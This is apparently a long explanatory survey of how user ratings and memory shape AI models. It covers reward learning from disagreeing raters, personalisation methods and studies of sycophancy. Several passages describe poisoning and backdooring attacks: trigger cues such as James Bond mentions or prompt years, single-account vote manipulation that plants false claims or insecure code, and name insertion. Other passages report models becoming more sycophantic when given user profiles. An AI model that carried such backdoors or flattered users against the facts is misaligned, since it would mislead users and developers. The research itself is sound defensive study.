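The ten heavy raters above asked the same kinds of question as everyone else. In practice, a heavy rater often uses the assistant for one kind of work. Suppose the ten ask only about programming, while the other 990 users give a tenth of their ratings on it. Support for style A is then 85% on programming questions and 40% on all others, because the ten rated none of those.

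The ten heavy raters' influence depends on the reward model. If the model learns separate preferences for programming and for everything else, they will determine the style of programming answers and have no effect on recipes or travel plans. If it learns one preference for style A that applies everywhere, A will get 65% support on every question. Real reward models fall in between. A heavy rater's influence is more likely to stay within the topics they rate when the model can easily tell their prompts from other users', and when other users have rated the same feature on other topics and disagreed. It is more likely to spread when the feature appears in answers on every topic and few other people have rated it.

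A reward meant for one narrow purpose can affect a model's behavior more widely. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT began to mention goblins and similar creatures in its metaphors, and its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. A reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

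OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them, though from a much lower starting rate. OpenAI also explained how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers reuse some of a model's own answers as examples in later training, which can pass the habit to the next version. GPT-5.5 had already started training when staff found the cause, and it used such words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. A faulty reward caused the habit, and heavy raters played no part. But a reward model that had learned a quirk from a few people's ratings could spread it in the same way.

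Other experiments show that corrupted training examples can affect a model's behavior on other tasks, though the effect is tied to a particular cue. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues corrupted a small part of the examples used to teach models to follow instructions. They labeled some negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. The trained models then classed nearly all negative texts that mentioned Bond as positive, across 13 tasks not seen in training. The models' accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

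The cue can also extend beyond the examples in the training data. In *PoisonBench* (2025), Fu, Sharma and colleagues reversed some preferences between answers and labelled those prompts with the year 2024 or 2025, and the unaltered prompts with 2022 or 2023. After training on this data, Llama-3-8B, an open model, scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and 27 on those dated 2024 and 2025. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, which were not in the training data. The model had apparently learned to behave differently from 2024 onwards. A developer who tested only the years in the data, or left out the year, would have underestimated the change.

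### Why the majority's favourite can lose

Limiting heavy raters does not settle how training should combine the views of people who disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell treat the rater's identity as *hidden context*, meaning something that affects the ratings but that the reward model does not receive. They prove that without this information, standard preference learning, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons, ranks answers by *Borda count*. This voting rule gives each answer a point for every answer that a voter ranks below it.

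Suppose 55 users rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 | 55% |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 | 72.5% |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5% |

B wins by 145 points to 110, although 55 of the 100 users like A best. A narrowly beats both B and C, but every user prefers B to C. If a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.53 above A. These scores imply that B would beat A 63% of the time, but it would actually win 45% of the time.

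Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's observed average win rate. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer must equal its observed average. The predicted average rises with an answer's score, so the answer with the higher observed average must have the higher score.

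Whether this is a fault depends on what a developer wants. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with strong but narrower support. Ranking divisive answers lower may spare a large minority the answer they like least, but critics usually say it rewards bland answers.

The result also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone,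 however many there are. But giving more weight to strong feelings would favour whoever held the most extreme preferences.

Heavy raters can change this result, because A wins if its supporters supply more than two-thirds of the ratings. If each of the 55 rated twice as often as each of the 45, they would supply 71% and A would come first. A's supporters could also win by pretending to like B least. If they ranked the answers A, C, B, the totals would be 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive to misreport makes systems trained on ratings open to manipulation.

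The theorem assumes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from the available answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score independently of the others. The winner depends on which answers are available. Without C, the same users would choose A over B by 55 to 45. Paraphrases can also change the winner, because a language model can write the same answer in many ways. If the developer added eight paraphrases of A, and users were indifferent between the versions, A would overtake B.

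A real reward model also scores all answers with the same weights, so training it on one answer changes its scores for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Many developers also replace the votes on each comparison with the majority's choice before training. According to the survey, this leads to a different voting rule, called Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. In the example, A wins under Copeland.

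### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* to address this problem. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score. Theirs gives a range of possible scores and their probabilities, so a wide range is a sign to the developer that raters may be judging by different standards. One version describes the range by a mean and a variance, and the other assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

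The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters judged which answer was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. They did not give the reward model the instruction each rater had followed. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. A value near 1 suggests that little of the variation depends on hidden context.

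| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the mixed data contained conflicting standards. The researchers then scored answers by the bottom 1% of their range, which marks down any answer that some raters would strongly reject. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. The cautious scoring lowered this to 13.4% in the version with fixed scores, and accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same model favored the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts when it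 used its average scores.

Distributional learning only partly solves the problem of heavy raters. It captures disagreement, but it estimates the range from the same pooled ratings, so in the example of the thousand users, ten people would still supply half of the evidence for that range. Cautious scoring may even give a small group more power, because enough strong rejections could pull down the bottom of an answer's range and effectively veto it.

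The method also does not record which views belong together. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe two groups that value a series of outcomes differently. A range for each outcome cannot show whether one group loses every time or the losses alternate between the groups. They accept that this matters little when a developer scores single chatbot answers, but it becomes important in tasks with several steps.

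One alternative to a single average score is to keep a set of reward functions. The training software goes through the recorded preferences in random order, keeping only the candidate functions that agree with each one. If none agrees, it keeps all the remaining candidates and moves on. It repeats this with new random orders, so a preference that contradicts the majority's sometimes comes first, and the functions that agree with it survive. This protects minorities better, but each rating is a separate test, so a heavy rater's preferences would still come first more often than other people's.

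### Deliberate influence from one account

People may also rate answers in order to change the model. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, mostly at MIT, studied what one person could do with an ordinary account. That person can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but cannot edit the answers or access the developer's training data.

The researchers simulated this person's ratings and mixed them with ordinary preference data. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the mixture and checked the findings on a second model, Qwen 2.5-7B. In most runs, the attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples. The main training method, KTO, trains the model directly on votes for and against single answers.

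| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's share of the data | How often the model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 100 added to 10,000 | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure computer code, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
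| Insecure computer code, written freely | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False claims, written freely | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The model's results on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of ability would probably have missed the attack.

False claims were much harder to plant in free writing than in multiple choice. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them from the attacker, the model went back to its original knowledge when it answered in its own words. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model already knew how to write it and the votes only made it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behavior is easier than teaching a new fact, which fits the theory that training multiplies probabilities the model already has.

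The effect was smaller with DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of answers. The model chose the false claim about the invented animal in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of free answers. The researchers call this comparable to their main result of 51–65%, but it is far lower.

One determined person could easily supply 100 or 200 ratings, but could not realistically supply 10%, or even 1%, of all the ratings for a large assistant. Meta's experiment with heart reactions, for example, used a million examples, so 100 would be 0.01%, about a hundredth of the smallest share Hillel and colleagues report. They argue that the number of malicious ratings matters more than the share, because ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to cancel them. They cite other research on corrupted training data that reached the same conclusion. If they are right, someone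 who rates answers on an obscure subject could influence the model even when the dataset is very large, because few other people will have rated that subject. However, their own tests stopped at 10,000 ordinary examples.

Fu and colleagues tested much smaller shares, but with a stronger attacker who could edit the preferred answers in the dataset. The attacker inserted the name of a company or a political topic into answers to prompts that contained a set phrase. As the attacker's share of the data rose from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of the rate at which models used the name rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, their fitted line gives about 0.06% of answers with no corrupted data and 4.5% when the share is 3%. At a share of 0.01%, the rate is only about 1.4% higher, in relative terms, than with no corrupted data. This suggests that very small shares do little,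 but it does not settle the dispute, because Fu and colleagues varied the share within one dataset, so the number of corrupted examples rose with it.

Vulnerability also varied greatly between models. With 3% of HH-RLHF corrupted, the average increase in use of the four targets ranged from under 1 percentage point to about 82 across 22 models. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase rose from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the one with 14 billion weights, then fell to 54 in the one with 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger of the two models was safer.

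Both studies used open models and simple training. A commercial developer usually combines user ratings with other rewards, tests each version before release, and may filter ratings in ways it does not disclose. Hillel and colleagues say they contacted the major providers about the weakness. Their study shows that the weakness exists, but it remains unknown how likely one account would be to succeed in exploiting it in a large assistant.

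### What defences cost honest minorities

A cap is the simplest protection against enthusiasts and attackers, since it limits each account whatever the user's motives. How much useful feedback it discards depends on who the heavy raters are. If the ten people in the example were the only ones who used the assistant in Welsh, the cap would reduce the evidence about Welsh answers from 5,000 ratings to 200, and it would protect nobody, because no other user rated those answers. A developer could avoid this by applying the cap separately to each kind of prompt, but that would give specialists more total influence. A cap on each account also does little against someone who controls many accounts.

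A second defence is to look for raters whose votes are unusual. On Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues compare each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. They calculate

**p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + number of earlier votes)**

where a vote for the second model counts as 1 and a vote for the first as 0. A small p means that few earlier voters made the same choice. The test adds up −2 ln p over a user's votes and flags the user if the sum is too large at any of five random points within the first 100 votes. *SciArena* (2025), a site where people compare AI answers about scientific literature, uses the same method.

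Chiang and colleagues tried the method on 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless text and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 abnormal users. The single false alarm may understate how often the method flags people with rare tastes, because the normal users were a random sample and would include few of them.

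Sincere people with rare views are at greater risk of being flagged. Suppose only 5 of 100 earlier voters preferred the second model in a pair. An honest user who also prefers it gets p = 6/101, or about 0.06, and adds about 5.6 to their sum. Ten such votes would bring the sum to about 56, well above the threshold of 35 for ten votes. An honest user with a more common minority view, who sided with 30 of 100 earlier voters each time, would reach only about 24 and pass.

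Ebert's filter also compares users with the consensus, but flags them only when chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100,000 cases. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. This strict threshold protects most dissenters, but someone who casts enough unusual votes will eventually exceed it, so the filter is most likely to flag people in the minority who rate often.

Instead of removing people, a developer could give each rater a trust score and weight their ratings by it. If trust means agreement with others, this reduces the influence of minorities. Suppose 80% of raters always want short answers and 20% always want long ones, and each person's trust score is the chance that they agree with a randomly chosen rater. The minority's score is 0.2 and the majority's is 0.8. The minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 6%, although nobody rated carelessly or dishonestly.

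Careless raters are also hard to separate from honest ones. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that a vote from someone who doesn't care often looks the same as a vote between two answers of nearly equal quality. It suggests comparing how each user ranks the models across many votes, or asking people to explain their choices. Explanations might help honest dissenters, but asking for them would probably reduce the already small number of raters. Attackers can also adapt. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) concludes that thorough protection is difficult and that tighter limits also catch more normal voters.

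Developers can also filter training examples rather than raters. Wan and colleagues removed the examples that their model predicted least well. This caught many of the corrupted examples but also discarded good data, and they judged the protection moderate. A rare but sincere preference may be just as hard to predict as a malicious one. For false claims and insecure code, developers can do better by checking the content itself, whoever rated it. A preference for brevity or warmth has no correct answer to check against, so developers have to decide how much each person's taste should count.

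Most of these defences require the developer to know which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic, for example, detaches rated conversations from user IDs, so it would have to apply any cap or trust score before that step or use another label for the account. Linking each person's ratings can also help minorities. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that a developer with only one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that splits evenly into two groups with strong opposite views. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal the groups.

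## How a model is adapted to one user

A developer who knows which user gave each piece of feedback can also use it to change only the answers that user receives. The shallowest methods add text about the user to the context window. Deeper ones change the model's calculations or weights while it answers that user. Two other methods leave the model unchanged. One selects among its answers, and the other sets how it approaches a task.

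### Notes that the software adds to the prompt

A text memory is a set of short notes, such as "The user is vegetarian", that the software copies into the context window when the user starts a conversation. Notes can change anything a typed instruction could, such as the facts the model takes into account or the length of its replies. They can't give the model an ability it lacks, and the model may overlook or misapply them. They also take up room in the context window, and the developer pays to process them along with every question.

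It is hard to decide what a model should write down about a user and when to rewrite it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes three generations of ChatGPT's memory. In the first, from 2024, ChatGPT wrote notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes went out of date, so a user who had returned home could still get advice about Singapore. In April 2025 the company added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through many past conversations and writes a summary of what seems useful. The 2026 version relies on this process and updates the summary over time, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. These summaries take extra computing power, and OpenAI could offer the new version to free users only after cutting the compute needed to serve them to about a fifth.

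### What ChatGPT wrote about 80 people

The most detailed study of these notes is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026). They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, who requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

The researchers traced each entry to the message that triggered it and searched that message for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". They found such a request for only 84 entries, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% on its own initiative. A keyword search can miss requests in other words, such as "from now on, answer in Spanish", so the true share of unrequested entries is probably a little lower. But in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found no sign of a request for 99.4% of 12,112 memories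 from 766 users. A language model labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass.

About 52% of the entries in the smaller study contained psychological information. One recorded a user's "fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Most were milder, because the category includes any preference or goal. Such desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, and emotions in 14%. Personal data, as the GDPR defines it, appeared in 28% of all entries. Specially protected data, such as health information, appeared in 7%, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked. The last two figures are rough, because the labels came from a model and matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

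Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries were grounded in what users had told ChatGPT. They measured this by counting how many of an entry's words also appeared in the user's history, which is a generous test, because a common word counts as a match wherever it occurs. The history also included ChatGPT's own earlier notes about the user. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the figure was 47%. A stricter check used a language model to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history:

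| Verdict | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

Some entries probably got low ratings because they came from uploaded files that the judge did not receive. Others were guesses. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which would be wrong if the request was for a friend's party. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) quotes the head of Microsoft AI as saying that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Gaertner objects that such a record consists less of what people said than of how a system interpreted it.

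Garimella classed about 65% of the notes as containing nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But 5.8% identified someone other than the user, such as a child or a colleague, who had no way of knowing about the note. One note contained a student's database username and password, copied from a homework question.

Dash and colleagues also trained models to predict what ChatGPT would store about a user and to suggest safer wording. Someone who types "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" could instead ask about strategies for quitting cannabis, and get similar advice without giving ChatGPT a personal fact to record. By the researchers' measure, more than 94% of the rewritten questions prevented ChatGPT from attributing sensitive information to the user.

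### Looking up past conversations

A developer can also keep the conversations themselves and search them when needed. In the usual design, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, software converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's new question the same way and copies the passages with the most similar lists into the context window.

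Retrieval can recover a detail that nobody thought worth noting, such as the exact wording of an old draft. A conversation becomes searchable soon after it happens, without a summary. The system has to store the conversations and run a search each time, and retrieval doesn't change the answer if the search misses the relevant passage. The user can read everything the system draws on, because it consists of their own chats.

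A search of stored preferences based only on the user's first message can miss ones that matter later in a long task. *Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a hotel. It has found that the user likes Sheraton hotels and needs a wake-up call, but it may still submit the booking without checking that the hotel offers one. The paper adds a second, smaller model that follows the agent's work. At each step, this model can do nothing, add a relevant note to the agent's context, or block an action that conflicts with a stored preference. In training, it scores 1 for the right choice, −1 for wrongly stopping the agent, and 0 for other mistakes. Without the penalty, it might learn to interrupt too often.

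### What the main assistants keep in late 2026

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all combine notes with access to past chats, but differ in how much of the stored material a user can inspect.

| Assistant | What it can draw on | How users can control it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail | Correct a summary, delete items, or ask it not to mention a subject |
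| Claude | Topic files that it writes during chats, and searches of past chats on paid plans | Read, edit or delete each file |
| Gemini | Past chats, saved facts, and connected Google services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube | Add facts, disconnect services, or turn personalisation off for one chat |
| Copilot | Past chats and, if the setting is on, data from other Microsoft products such as Bing | Ask what it knows, then tell it to remember or forget something |

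ChatGPT users see only part of what shapes the answers they get. OpenAI describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may leave things out, and the list of sources under an answer may be incomplete. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a subject less often but does not delete the information. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Claude's notes are easier to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the settings page lists everything Claude remembers, by topic, and searches of past chats appear as steps in the conversation. Claude does not save information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns that on, and it never saves government ID numbers or immigration status. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide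 what's in it* adds that Claude now writes notes during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards, so a changed deadline carries over to the next conversation.

Gemini draws on the widest range of a user's other data, since Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets it combine information from a person's email, photos, searches and viewing history. Users can also type in facts for Gemini to keep, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google has since extended memory of past chats to Gemini Live, the spoken version, Android Authority reported. Microsoft lets Copilot users opt out of model training and still keep personalisation, much as OpenAI does.

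Deleting a remembered fact can take several steps. ChatGPT and Claude both keep a note after the user deletes the chat it came from. Microsoft says the same is true of saved memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. To remove a fact that came from an email, a Gemini user has to delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect Gmail, because either source could supply the fact again.

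### Adjusting the model's calculations

Other methods store numbers instead of words. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to calculate new vectors from the old ones. A developer can intervene at the start of this process, in the middle, or throughout.

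A *learned prefix* is a short sequence of vectors that the developer places before those for the user's prompt. A text memory places notes in the same position, but the prefix vectors do not correspond to any words. To find them, the developer freezes the model's weights and adjusts only these vectors until the answers the user preferred become more probable. Li and colleagues used a related method to train their user vectors. A prefix can capture a preference that the user has never managed to describe, but it changes only when the developer repeats the training with new feedback. The user could ask the developer to delete the prefix, but would learn nothing by reading it.

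*Activation steering* works in the middle. The software adds a vector v to the vector h that a chosen layer produces:

**h′ = h + α_u · v**

One common way to find v is to run the model on many brief answers and many long ones, average the vectors that a layer produces for each set, and subtract the long-answer average from the brief-answer average. The result is a direction for brevity, and α_u sets how far to push the model in that direction for user u. Changing one number after each piece of feedback takes so little compute that a phone can do it. But steering can only strengthen or weaken tendencies the model already has, and pushing too hard degrades the text.

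*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies steering to an assistant that offers help without waiting for a request. People differ in when they welcome an interruption and how much they want the assistant to do unasked. The researchers first trained a model on simulated interactions with 1,000 invented people to teach it how these preferences vary. The assistant then adapted to each user on their own device, by steering in response to simple feedback, and sent nothing back to a central model.

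A *personal adapter* changes the calculation throughout the model. In LoRA, the developer leaves a large grid of shared weights W untouched and adds the product of two thin grids trained for one user:

**W_u = W + B_u A_u**

If the weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. The user's matrices B_u and A_u could be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The developer trains B_u and A_u on the user's writing, ratings or corrections, and loads them whenever that user sends a message.

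An adapter can change more than the other methods can. It can teach the model a personal writing style or a set of facts without using any of the context window. With only a few examples, though, training may fit their accidental features. A later section covers ways to limit this by using other users' data. The user can delete the adapter but cannot read it or remove the effect of one conversation. To remove that effect, the developer would normally have to train a new adapter on the remaining data.

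### Choosing among answers with a personal reward model

A developer can leave the language model unchanged and personalise the scores that rank its answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people, while varying the answers in proportion to their support gives everyone the answer they like less about half the time. A system that scored answers by each person's taste could satisfy everyone.

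Barreto and colleagues' model multiplies shared features of an answer by personal coefficients, as in the formula Kang uses, λ_u · φ(x, y). It learns the features from many people's comparisons and then freezes them. For a new user, it has to learn only the coefficients, which they describe as a simple problem that the model can solve using a few of that user's comparisons.

Ana's thumbs-up for a short, warm reply did not show which quality she liked, but a few comparisons could. If she usually picks the shorter of two answers, whether or not it is the warmer one, the fitted coefficients might be 0.2 for warmth and −1.5 for length. Suppose the assistant now writes three candidates and scores each feature as 0 or 1:

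| Candidate | Warmth | Length | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and warm | 1 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Short and cool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short and warm | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The software shows the user the third candidate. It can refit her coefficients within moments of a new rating, but writing several candidates takes several times as much computation as writing one, and she can only get answers that the model produced. She would also have trouble interpreting her coefficients, because the features they apply to are learned in training and have no names.

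Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how well the ratings collected for training can represent a whole population. If the number of raters is fixed, some error remains no matter how many ratings each person gives. If the total number of ratings is fixed, the best bound on the error comes from collecting one rating from each of many people. Many ratings from a few people are therefore poor data for learning the shared features too. In experiments with language models, the personalized reward model's advantage over one that ignores who is rating grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. When people agree, personalizing gives the model more to learn without any benefit.

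### A small policy that directs an agent

When an agent books travel or handles files, the user may care more about the choices it makes than about its prose. It can consult its memory, search the web, ask a question or simply answer. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a layer called FABLE that makes these choices for one user while the agent stays frozen.

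Before each task, FABLE chooses a combination of memory use, method of getting information and response style, and turns it into instructions for the agent. Afterwards it receives a single score for the whole interaction. FABLE assigns a value to each component and to pairs of components, so a poor score after a needless question also makes it less likely to choose other combinations that involve asking questions. To discover untested preferences, it uses *Thompson sampling*. It keeps a range of plausible values for each component and pair and draws from that range at random, so it tries uncertain options more often at first.

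Permissions work differently from preferences. If the user has forbidden access to memory, FABLE removes that option before choosing, so it never tries it. A user's sign-up answers set only the starting values, which later feedback can overturn. The stored state is small and refers to recognisable choices, so a developer could show it to the user in plain language. FABLE needs no access to the agent's weights, so it suits developers who rent a model from another company, but it cannot make the agent better at the task itself.

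### What the measured gains reward

Researchers and companies report clear gains from these methods, on tasks that mostly measure whether a system uses what it has stored.

| System | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's 2026 memory | Use a remembered fact | 2024 and 2025 versions | 82.8%, up from 41.5% and 67.9% |
| ChatGPT's 2026 memory | Follow a stated preference | Earlier memory | 71.3%, up from 31.4% |
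| ChatGPT's 2026 memory | Allow for the passage of time | 2025 version | 75.1%, up from 52.2% |
| Pulse | Long tasks with user preferences, on two benchmarks | Other memory methods | 71.9% and 46.4%, the highest on each |
| FABLE | Simulated customer-service tasks | The same agent without FABLE | Reward +0.077; match to preferred level of detail +0.281 |
| Steering, in Xuan and colleagues | Offering help at the right moment | An untuned assistant, and one that responds directly | Better timing; more satisfaction among 34 participants |

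The ChatGPT figures are OpenAI's own, as The Decoder reported them. In OpenAI's recall test, the model is rewarded for correctly using relevant information about the user. In the preference test, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. These are reasonable goals for an assistant that plans meals or trips. Neither test covers cases where the user's stored opinion is wrong, and testing whether a profile makes a model more sycophantic requires a separate kind of experiment.

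FABLE's gains were also limited to preferences. It tied for the highest average task completion rate, but its lead over the unmodified agent was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The benchmark measures how fast FABLE finds a preference for more or less detail that the researchers chose in advance, whereas real preferences change and can be vague.

Participants in the steering study reported more trust and comfort as the assistant adapted over several sessions, and steering performed about as well as RLHF while running entirely on the device. This supports the claim that a small adjustment can replace a more resource-intensive one. But the flattering version of GPT-4o also did well on measures of satisfaction, so these reports alone don't show that the adapted assistant gave people better help.

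### Why products store text rather than personal weights

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft describe memory in terms of notes, summaries, connected data and past chats, and none of them describes training weights for an individual consumer. The storage that per-user weights would need is only a small part of the reason. The sizes below assume a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, stored at two bytes per number, with an adapter for two square weight matrices in each layer.

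| Stored for one user | Approximate size | Can the user read it? | Does it work with a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words of notes | 3 kilobytes | Yes | Yes |
| One steering vector | 8 kilobytes | No | Not reliably |
| Prefix of 20 vectors | 160 kilobytes | No | Not reliably |
| LoRA adapter | 8.4 megabytes | No | Not reliably |
| 100 reward coefficients | 200 bytes | Only if the features have names | Yes, if the reward model stays the same |

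About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Adapters for that many users would take up about 4.2 petabytes, which a large company can afford to store. Training them is harder. If each adapter took one minute on one chip, a single round of training would occupy about 950 chips for a year. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and each could have required another round, because an adapter is a correction to one set of weights. Notes about a user can be reused with a new model unchanged.

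Personal weights also make the service harder to run. Processing many users' messages through the same weights at once saves money. Software can apply a different adapter to each message in a batch, but it has to fetch the adapters and keep them in fast memory. User-specific text needs no special handling, since every message already arrives with its own context.

Many developers cannot train personal weights because they build on a proprietary model whose owner does not let them change it. Jin and colleagues give this as a reason for working outside the model. Xuan and colleagues point to a shortage of data, since earlier methods often need a long history or explicit preferences from each user, which a new customer does not have. A written note about a new customer is useful after a single sentence from them.

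Text is also easier to correct than an adapter. A user who finds "User likes Nirvana" in a list can delete it and expect recommendations to change in the next conversation, but nobody could find the same mistake among an adapter's four million numbers. Users can also move text between assistants. Gaertner describes a tool Google released in March 2026 that lets users paste what another assistant remembers about them into Gemini, and Anthropic offers an experimental way to move memories in and out of Claude.

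## Does a profile of the user make the model more sycophantic?

When an assistant keeps notes about a user, its context window contains that person's opinions and self-image as well as their question. OpenAI suspected that memory had worsened sycophancy for some users during the GPT-4o incident. Researchers have since tested this idea by giving models the same question with and without information about the person asking. Most models were more sycophantic with this information, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models, and much of the effect did not depend on who the user was.

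### Real conversations and the notes made from them

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations with 38 students at American colleges, who used a study chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept one continuous conversation for each student, with an average of 90 questions and about 34,000 tokens.

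The researchers then had five models answer ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as *agreement sycophancy* if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. A language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 answers.

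Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's own conversations in the context window, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
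| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Jain and colleagues write these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points because they come from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30% of its answers without context and in roughly 75% with a memory profile.

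For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations behind it. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user, but their experiment can't separate the two effects. They also could not test the memory features of commercial assistants, because companies do not offer these to outside developers.

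The researchers also filled the context window with conversations of the same length, about facts and writing tasks, that contained nothing about the student. Agreement sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Some of the apparent response to the user is therefore a response to having a long text in the context window. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the researchers excluded cases where the model produced gibberish, which happened with 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the students' own.

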